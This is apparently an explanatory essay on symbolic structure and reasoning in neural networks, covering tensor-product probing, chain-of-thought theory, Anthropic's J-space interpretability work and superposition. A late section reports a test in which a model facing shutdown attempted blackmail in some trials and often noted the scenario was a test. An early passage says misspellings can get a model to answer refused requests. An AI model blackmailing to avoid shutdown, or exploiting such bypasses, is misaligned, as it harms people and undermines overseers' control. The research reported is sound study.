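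These examples make it hard to believe that the network had a clean set of rules, but they don't show that it did worse than people. They come from the three languages, out of 200, on which the network did worst. Nobody gave those languages to human participants, and people got nearly a fifth of the answers wrong in the language they did learn. The network also had to answer in a single pass. Woydt and colleagues think a learner should guess the rules, check the guess against the examples and correct it. They see important progress towards this in language models that learn to reason in steps. The mistakes of a network with 1.4 million weights are therefore weak evidence about current assistants.

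Griffiths and colleagues, including Brenden Lake, reached a more favourable verdict in August 2025. They compared networks with people instead of with an ideal rule-follower, and found the two comparable. About 67% of the sentences that the 2019 language model GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Later models could write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have read. People and language models both judge an argument's validity less well when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. Griffiths and colleagues still saw a gap, because a misspelling or a change of capital letters could lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse, and someone following a rule would not behave that way.

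Their caveat about training data from symbolic systems applies especially to Lake and Baroni's 100,000 languages, since a symbolic program generated them all. But Griffiths and colleagues also conclude that if a network without built-in symbols behaves as people do, that behaviour is no longer evidence that people have symbols in their heads. Supporters of the classical view therefore need new evidence, and one place to look is inside the networks.

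### How to store who chases whom

Language models represent words as lists of numbers, and much research on their activations assumes that the models represent several things at once by adding the lists together. Addition ignores order, so if "cats" is (3, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 2), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" are both (4, 3), leaving out the verb for simplicity. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of recording which thing has which position or property. The same difficulty arises in telling 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P".

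A network could have a separate list for every pairing of word and grammatical position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 50,000 words and 20 positions, it would need a million lists, whereas 50,020 would be enough if words and positions had separate lists. What the network learned about cats as subjects would also not transfer to cats as objects.

Smolensky's tensor products avoid both problems by multiplying a list of numbers for the word, called the filler, by a list for its position, called the role. The roles in the earlier example with John and Mary made each name especially easy to recover, but the method also works when roles overlap, as they probably do in a trained network. Let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" be (1, 1). Multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role gives a small grid, written here with a slash between its two rows.

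| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats: 3, 0 / 1, 0 | dogs: 1, 0 / 2, 0 |
| Object | dogs: 1, 1 / 2, 2 | cats: 3, 3 / 1, 1 |
| Sum | 4, 1 / 3, 2 | 4, 3 / 3, 1 |

The first column of both sums is (4, 3), the same as in plain addition, but the second column differs between the sentences. The second column gives the object. Subtracting it from the first column gives the subject, which is cats (3, 1) in the first sentence and dogs (1, 2) in the second.

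Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state the general procedure. If the fillers are f₁, f₂ and so on, and their roles are r₁, r₂ and so on, the whole structure is

f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …,

where ⊗ stands for the multiplication in the table. To recover a filler, one multiplies the sum by a list u that gives 1 when multiplied by that filler's role and 0 with every other role. For the subject, u is (1, −1), and for the object it is (0, 1). Such lists always exist if no role is a weighted sum of the others.

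A network could store this structure in a form that nobody would recognise. For example, if it stores the sums and differences of the numbers in each row, the grid for "cats chase dogs" becomes 5, 3, 5, 1. A person wouldn't recognise "cats" in these numbers, but the next layer can undo the mixing with its own weights. So even if a network's activations look like noise, that isn't evidence that they lack structure.

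### Replacing activations with a formula

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, later looked for them in networks not designed to use them (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026). Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow in a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network reads the letters and compresses them into a single list of numbers, E. The other half writes the reversed letters using only E.

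1. The researchers train the network until it reverses new lists perfectly.
2. They guess what the fillers and roles are. The fillers are the letters, and the roles might be "first", "second" and so on.
3. They fit a formula, E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Gradient descent finds the numbers for every letter and role, along with the mixing weights W and b, that bring the formula's result as close as possible to the network's own E.
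4. They take lists that they didn't use for fitting, discard the half of the network that reads, and give the formula's result to the half that writes. The score is the share of lists that come out reversed without a single mistake.

McCoy and colleagues compared five guesses about the roles. For the list Q M Z C, they work like this:

| Type of role | Role of M | Result for list-reversing networks |
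|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | second | poor |
| Position from the right | third from last | nearly as good as both positions |
| Both positions | second, and third from last | at least 99.98% in each of ten networks |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | worse than both positions |
| None | present somewhere | poor |

When the roles were each letter's positions from the left and from the right, the formula could replace the network's entire reading half with almost no effect on the output. Positions from the right mattered most, which makes sense because the network has to start with the last letter.

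The failures in the table are as informative as the success, because a good fit would mean little if the formula were flexible enough to imitate anything. Numbering letters from the left is a sensible way to store a list, but the formula based on it fitted badly. The formula that fitted best, based on both positions, has only 21 roles. The one with the most adjustable numbers has 729 roles based on neighbouring letters, which resemble the overlapping triples in the past-tense model of 1986.

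McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network, including transformers, and with two more tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends. The formula with both positions averaged at least 97.3% in every case. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant. The formula without roles did reasonably well on this task, so the networks seem to develop roles largely when the task requires them.

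### From letter lists to language models

The researchers then studied seven language models with public weights, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A language model has no single list of numbers for a sentence, so they used the activations at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence might collect. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from those activations. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it never made a mistake. It was equally accurate when they instead gave it the output of a formula that used the roles subject, verb and object.

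For more complicated sentences, the extra network reconstructed the text more accurately from the formula than from the activations the formula was imitating. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96% of sentences word for word from the formula and 71% from the real activations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model contains a slightly blurred version of the structure and that the formula supplies a clean one. They also found that roles based on word order fitted the activations at the full stop better than roles based on grammar.

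Since the extra network did the reconstructing, this experiment can't show that the language model itself uses the structure. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the model's activations with ones computed from the formula, at every layer and for every token that varied from one problem to the next, and let the model finish the task. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". With these roles, accuracy was at most about 2.4 percentage points below the model's own. Analyzing this one model took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

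### Moving a word by changing numbers

Because the formula is a sum, anyone who knows the parts can replace one with another. Subtracting the part for cats as subject (3, 0 / 1, 0) from the grid for "cats chase dogs" and adding one for wolves as subject, say (2, 0 / 5, 0), gives (3, 1 / 7, 2). Recovering the subject from this new grid gives (2, 5), which is wolves, and the object is still dogs.

McCoy and colleagues made such changes to the real activations of GPT-OSS. For example, they took the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", subtracted the part for "clever" describing the subject, and added the part for "clever" describing the object. The model then continued as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the activations for the arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 types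 of change, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average.

The researchers could usually replace a word by altering the activations at that word, but to move one they also had to alter the activations at later words. The model therefore seems to spread information about structure more widely than information about which words are present.

McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences to test whether these changes only alter word positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", they moved "popular" to the librarian, which shifts it from fifth word to eighth. The same move in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" also shifts it from fifth to eighth, but the change of grammatical role is different. If only word order mattered, the numbers that made one change would also make the other. For these sentences, the right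 numbers worked every time and swapping them between the two sentences never worked. The contrast was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses, where the swapped numbers worked in up to 61% of cases. GPT-OSS apparently uses grammatical roles, but also some word order.

These experiments answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the parts of a tensor product can't influence what the system does next. In GPT-OSS, changing the part that stands for "clever" changes the sentence the model writes.

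### Pairs that the formula had never seen

A good fit doesn't by itself prove that a network combines words and roles systematically. With enough adjustable numbers, the formula could learn "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the formula fitted well even on a network they had built to store every word-role pair separately.

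They therefore fitted the formula again while withholding some pairs. For the letter networks, for instance, they left out every list with C in third place. If a network stores each pair separately, the other pairs give no information about what "C in third place" should look like. The formula can then only put the letters from the fitted pairs in their places and arrange the rest at random. With three withheld pairs there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. The formula did far better than this for nearly all the letter networks, for the seven language models, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. It failed, as expected, on the network built to store pairs separately.

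Some of these results depended on a penalty that McCoy and colleagues applied to the formula for using more numbers than it needed, which pushed it to reuse the same lists for a word or role wherever it occurred. The penalty mattered most for the activations at the full stop. In the three language models on which they tried different strengths of penalty, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was 0% without it and between 86% and 90% with it. It mattered much less for most of the letter networks and GPT-OSS tasks. Without it, the formula was right at least 79% of the time on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks when two pairs were unfamiliar.

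The network had already been trained on the pairs withheld from the formula. The experiment therefore shows that a network represents familiar combinations consistently, but not that it could handle new ones, which is what SCAN tests. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object.

To explain this failure, McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build an orderly code for the combinations in its training data but have arbitrary codes for the others. They draw an analogy with an older kind of language model, a table with one list of numbers for each word, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its list would have stayed arbitrary, because the table's pattern came only from training. The failure on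 "jump twice" might therefore be compatible with an orderly code for "walk twice" and "run twice". Paul Soulos and colleagues found such structure in 2020, when they applied DISCOVER to recurrent networks trained on SCAN.

### Expressions without processes

The researchers have to supply the roles. Another version of the method finds its own, but McCoy and colleagues preferred tasks where they could make sensible guesses about the roles. A richer set of roles also fits at least as well as a simpler one it contains, so when a formula that uses positions from both ends succeeds, the network may be using positions from only one end. And a short program could do each of these tasks perfectly, which is not true of ordinary conversation.

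The formula is also incomplete. Zhang and McCoy fitted similar formulas to the activations of three language models processing simple sentences, and these accounted for somewhat more than 60% of the variation. Some of the rest may be irrelevant to the sentence, but nobody has shown that all of it is.

DISCOVER's most important limit is that it identifies a structure in the activations without explaining how the network produces or uses it. Most networks have no step that multiplies fillers by roles. In Newell and Simon's terms, McCoy and colleagues have found expressions inside networks but not the processes that change them, and a rule is a process. When GPT-OSS turns an active sentence into a passive one, its activations record which noun is the subject. Researchers have to trace the computation to find out whether one general procedure then moves that noun or many partial ones combine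 to move it.

### What remains of the classical dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without a combinatorial code can't explain why thought is systematic, while a network with one merely implements a symbol system. The 2026 results show that ordinary training can produce such a code. This counts against some connectionists' hope that a theory of intelligence could do without symbols. It also weakens the classical argument that the code explains why thought is systematic. If a network can have the code and still fail on "jump twice", the code alone can't explain why people succeed.

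McCoy and colleagues answer the charge that networks merely implement symbol systems with Smolensky's 1988 position that networks only approximate them. They point out that their changes to GPT-OSS worked only about 90% of the time. This is weak evidence, since a change can also fail because the researchers guessed the roles slightly wrong. The blurred structure at the full stop is better evidence, because the clean formula and the real activations gave measurably different results there.

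It now matters whether the blur is useful. McCoy and colleagues think it may help networks with the parts of language that don't follow strict rules, but so far the clean formula has done about as well as the real activations, or better. If the formula could also replace the activations in ordinary conversation without making the model worse, the symbolic description would be complete for practical purposes, and Smolensky accepted that this would be a defeat for his view. If the model became much worse, it would be wrong to say that the network merely implements a symbol system.

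The evidence against the classical view would be stronger if a training method reliably produced networks that passed tests like SCAN, including those with longer commands and new sentence structures, and nobody could find fillers and roles in them. This would be systematic behaviour without a combinatorial code, but establishing it would take a long search, because researchers who found no structure might only have guessed the wrong roles.

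Experiments on how networks learn could challenge connectionism more seriously. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on roughly what a child hears and sees do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. If such networks still lacked these abilities as training methods improved, while networks with built-in symbols acquired them from the same data, it would suggest that people don't get their rules from experience alone.

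## Whether networks do more than perceive and react

A reflex connects a situation directly to a response, as when a hand pulls back from a hot stove. Critics of connectionism often describe a trained network as a huge collection of reflexes. On this view, any reasoning must come from somewhere else, such as a symbolic program. The description fits the Atari networks fairly well, and researchers can test whether it fits a language model. A system that reasons should work out intermediate results and use them in later steps. It should also be able to use one piece of information in many ways, including some that training did not cover separately.

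### The limit on a single pass

The critics are right that one pass through a transformer allows only a limited number of sequential steps. The network computes each token with a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A longer prompt gives every layer more positions to process at once, but it doesn't add layers. A model with 60 layers has about 60 rounds of computation that can build on one another, whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand.

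*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, turns this observation into a theorem. It shows that everything a single pass can compute belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit of simple gates can solve these problems without getting deeper as the input grows, although it may need many more gates. The gates can test whether most of their inputs are on, so the circuit can count. The limit comes from processing all positions in parallel, which also makes it practical to train transformers on a massive scale. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any equally parallel design to have similar restrictions.

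Some puzzles can't be solved by counting. One starts with five letters in a row, ABCDE, and has two moves. Move X takes the first letter and puts it in third place, which turns ABCDE into BCADE. Move Y takes the third letter and puts it at the end, which turns ABCDE into ABDEC. The task is to read a list of moves and give the final order of the letters. Counting the Xs and Ys isn't enough, because X followed by Y gives BCDEA, while Y followed by X gives BDAEC. The two moves can produce 60 different orders, so a random guess has a 1 in 60 chance of being right.

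A network that must answer at once has to combine all the moves within its layers. It could merge neighbouring moves in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Eight moves would take three rounds and 1,000 would take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can do tasks of this kind if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed depth may therefore matter little for short inputs, but some lists of moves are too long for it unless a widely accepted conjecture about computation is false.

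### What writing the steps down adds

A model can get round this limit by writing out the order after each move. For the moves X, Y, X, Y, it would write:

| Move | Order |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| X | BCADE |
| Y | BCDEA |
| X | CDBEA |
| Y | CDEAB |

Each line depends only on the line above it and the next move, so the model can work it out in a single pass. The model then runs again with the new line as part of its input. AI researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought.

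*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of a chain depends on its length. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can keep track of moves like these in a list of any length. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof sets the weights so that each written token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It assumes a slightly idealised transformer, and it doesn't show that training would find such weights.

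Small networks behave much as the theory predicts. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a version of the puzzle in which each move could be any of the 60 rearrangements. Networks that wrote down the order after every move were always right, even with 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this text with filler before the network answered, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing. They also trained networks to answer without writing, but showed them the correct order after every move during training. With two layers, these networks kept track of about eight moves; with four, about 30; and with eight, about 110.

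Networks trained to write only some of the orders did no better than guessing. A four-layer network can combine several moves in one pass, so this looks like a failure of training rather than a limit imposed by the network's depth.

He and colleagues also tested larger models on mathematics problems. They let each model finish its reasoning, then replaced the text with filler and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the scores of four models fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points. One of them, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. Part of the drop occurred because the deleted text usually contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences instead of replacing them lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the models could still find the sentence with the answer. The experiment therefore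 can't show that every sentence was a real step in the reasoning. But without the text the models solved only 13% to 33% of MATH-500, so they couldn't reach the answer to most of the problems in a single pass.

A single pass may deserve to be called a reflex, at least on long problems, but a model that writes and rereads its own steps can use many passes. The model is still reacting to what is on the page, but so is a person doing long division, who reacts to one line of figures by writing the next. In both cases, the reasoning consists of writing lines that make the next step possible.

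### A rhyme chosen in advance

There is also evidence that models take intermediate steps they never write down. In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described a test of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the computation and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Without planning, the model would have started looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

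They then changed those activations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added "green" instead, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" but no longer rhymed. The planned word therefore affected the words before it.

Lindsey's group later found the same kind of planning by another method, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light".

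### The Jacobian lens

People can describe some of what goes on in their minds, such as a plan for dinner, but not how they keep their balance. Starting from this fact, Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that prepare a model to output a particular word, even if it never does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps.

1. Take the list of numbers at one layer and one position in a text. Calculate how a tiny change to each number would change the final layer's numbers, both there and at later positions. Mathematicians call a table of such slopes a Jacobian.
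2. Average the slopes over many positions in 1,000 texts. This removes effects that are peculiar to one text and leaves the general tendency.
3. Multiply the activations by the average slopes, then turn the result into a score for every token, as the model does at the end of an ordinary pass.

In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where h is the list of activations, J the average slopes, and W the model's own weights for scoring tokens. "Norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Suppose, leaving out the rescaling, that a list has only two activations, 2 and 1, and that J and W together give them slopes of 3 and −1 for "spider". The score for "spider" is then 3·2 − 1·1 = 5. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

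Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for what a model can represent by combining a few of these word patterns. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, about 25 patterns are typically active at one position, and these account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they give the next token. In the layers between, they are often words for something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

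The lens can find only concepts that have their own token, and it gives them as an unordered list. A reading may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. McCoy and colleagues' formula recovers that kind of information from activations.

### Unspoken steps

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readings in the middle layers include "spider". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

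A critic could explain this result without any intermediate step. Neil Armstrong's name, for instance, might call up "Moon" by association, without reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a similar explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and get Paris, without first identifying the country. Swapping France for another country would then be a roundabout way of swapping the answer.

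If a network computed the intermediate concept and the answer at the same time, swapping either one should take effect at the same depth in the network. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. Arithmetic gives more direct evidence of a sequence. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass, 21 came to the top of the readings first, then 42, then 49.

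Nanda found the case for such a working memory compelling, and he and two students replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. But the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate, perhaps because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that Qwen answered them by association. So for now, the paper's best evidence that a model can work through a sequence of steps within one pass comes from Anthropic's own models.

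### One pattern, many uses

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same internal patterns for different computations. While Sonnet 4.5 processed prompts about France's capital, language and continent, they replaced its pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China", and it answered as if the prompts had named China. A separate reflex for each question would not explain why one change altered all the answers. Across 16 types of question about countries, animals, months and numbers, though, the swap gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens missed the patterns it uses for them.

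The patterns also affect what the model says about itself. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it, replacing the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed the answer to "rugby". They also split the activations for various concepts into the part within the J-space and the rest. The J-space part carried only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

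Instructions can change the readings too. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence correctly, and partway through the word "crookedly" the readings contained "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A topic appeared in the readings most often when the model was told to think about it, less often when it was told to ignore it, and least often when it was given no instruction.

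### Tasks that don't need the J-space

One experiment used passages written in a language, such as Spanish, that the text never named. The researchers swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Usual result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
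| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes, at an inserted French sentence | Yes |

The model needs to detect the language for all five tasks, but the swap affected only the three that involve naming the language or using it to find something else. Most of the model's training is in continuing text, which seems to rely on other activations. Line lengths gave a similar result. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the readings. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared. Changing the forties to sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke lines.

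The researchers then removed the ten strongest patterns at every position across a band of layers, except patterns for words the model was about to say. When the band was wide enough, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model still wrote fluently, and its predictions for ordinary text changed much less. It answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether a review was positive, and found answers in a passage almost as well as before. Its summaries, analogies, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on grade-school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that written text can partly replace the missing patterns.

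Removing the J-space also made answers to trivia questions much worse, although many of these require only one fact, so the boundary isn't simply between reasoning and habit. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it, but then automatic tasks would survive its removal by definition. The Spanish experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose tasks that clearly differ in how much flexibility they require.

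Removing particular patterns also changed what the model did in a staged scenario. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The readings included "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. With such patterns removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Nanda warns that the removal may have worked mainly by stopping the model from writing that the scenario was a test, which it wrote in 71% of trials before the removal and 3% after. If so, most of the change may have come from the written reasoning rather than a silent judgement.

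### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, many specialised brain systems work in parallel and unconsciously, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these systems can read from. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the theory, see close parallels with the J-space. It holds a small selection of information that the model can report and use flexibly, while routine work goes on outside it. Nobody designed the J-space to do this. Their praise should carry somewhat less weight because the finding supports their own theory and they wrote the commentary in discussion with Anthropic's team.

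At their suggestion, the team tested whether the model could hold back an obvious answer. A passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to fail the second by saying "France". This is good evidence against the reflex view, because the "France" pattern mattered most when the model had to avoid the obvious answer.

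Dehaene and Naccache also have reservations. In people, something enters awareness suddenly and completely, and the first draft of the paper hadn't shown this for the J-space. The team later gave the model numerical blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. A capacity of 25 words also seemed high, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four items. Further tests suggested that many of the 25 words belong to the same idea, and that the model holds only about six unrelated words at a time.

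Their most important reservation concerns recurrence. In the brain, signals circulate through the same circuits and can sustain a thought without outside input, whereas a transformer runs forward once and only "in a reactive mode". They accept that successive layers can partly replace such loops, and that a model reading its own output has another kind of loop. What matters for reasoning is what happens between the input and the response, and a chess player also waits for the opponent's move before responding. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its weights, so it has no lasting memory of events. These differences bear more on whether it has a self or any experiences than on whether it can reason. The J-space can't settle whether it has experiences either. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay in the newsletter The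 Intrinsic Perspective, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness.

### New games and new theorems

Performance on unfamiliar problems is separate evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small interactive games that have no instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is. At the launch in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". It scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the software around a network can matter a lot. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

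AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came in November 2026. Later that month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier noted in "Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2" that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. In December Anthropic published a counterexample, found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The magazine Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

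A network that could only repeat stored answers would not have produced these proofs, because nobody knew the answers yet. The matrix result contradicted what many experts believed. These systems can therefore reach correct new conclusions through long arguments, so the reflex view is wrong about what systems built on networks can do.

We can learn much less from the results about how the models work. A model working on a proof may write many pages of notes, abandon most of its attempts and use a proof checker, so we can't tell from its success how much reasoning happens in a single pass through the network. Gurnee and colleagues studied earlier models, mostly on problems with one or two unspoken steps. A newer model might find a proof by applying general rules or by combining thousands of narrower habits with the help of its notes, and either method could produce the same proof.

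## What the units of a network's computation are

Researchers would have to follow a model's computation step by step to find out whether it reached a proof by general rules or by thousands of narrower habits, and this requires dividing the computation into parts. The obvious parts are neurons. From about 2020, most researchers believed that single neurons in a large network were too muddled to study, so they built tools to work around them. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that neurons are much easier to read than most researchers had believed.

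### The cat and car neuron

Concepts share units in Smolensky's distributed representations, which gave people a reason to expect that single units would be hard to interpret. If John is represented as (1, 1) and Mary as (1, −1), the first unit has the same value for both, so that unit alone doesn't show which of them is in the sentence.

The early layers of image networks turned out to be easier to read than this. InceptionV1, which Google built in 2014, has neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. But in 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in one of its later layers, 4e:55, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to things that look unrelated to an observer. They could interpret almost no neurons in the network's last layer.

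A mixed neuron's connections are also hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron that responds to both cars and cats feeds one that detects wheels. The connection makes sense for cars but not for cats, so someone tracing the computation has to check other neurons to find out which was in the picture, and those neurons may be mixed too.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction among the activations. Two activations make a point on a plane. Two features at right angles fit on the plane without affecting each other, but a third has to overlap with them. The most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart:

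A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, term by term, adds the products and applies ReLU.

| Active features | Activations | Sums for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
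| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the first two rows are interference. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes it and the reading is perfect. When A and B are both active, each comes out at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

Whether the overlapping arrangement is better than leaving a feature out depends on how often features are active together. If each is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that stored A and B at right angles and left out C would be wrong every time C was active. The squared error, summed over the three features, averages about 0.00015 for the overlapping arrangement and 0.01 for leaving out C, which is about 66 times as large. If each feature is active half the time, the averages are 0.56 and 0.50, so leaving one out is better.

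Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two activations and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them despite the interference. Networks without the final ReLU never did this. Small networks could also calculate absolute values while the features overlapped, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. The layers of a real network have thousands of activations, so they have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, with far less interference than in the example. Elhage and colleagues warned, though, that it was very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real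 networks.

Superposition would make neurons hard to read. In the example, the first activation is −0.5 both when B is active and when C is. But polysemantic neurons are an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation for them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that serve more than one feature. Neurons can also serve several features when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Smolensky's code for John and Mary has two units for two people, yet both units respond to both people. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what its inputs have in common.

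### A second network to untangle the first

If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of the one they want to understand. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, one number for each entry in a learned dictionary of features, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

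f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
x̂ = Df + b

E, D, b and c are weights and biases. Training adjusts them to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

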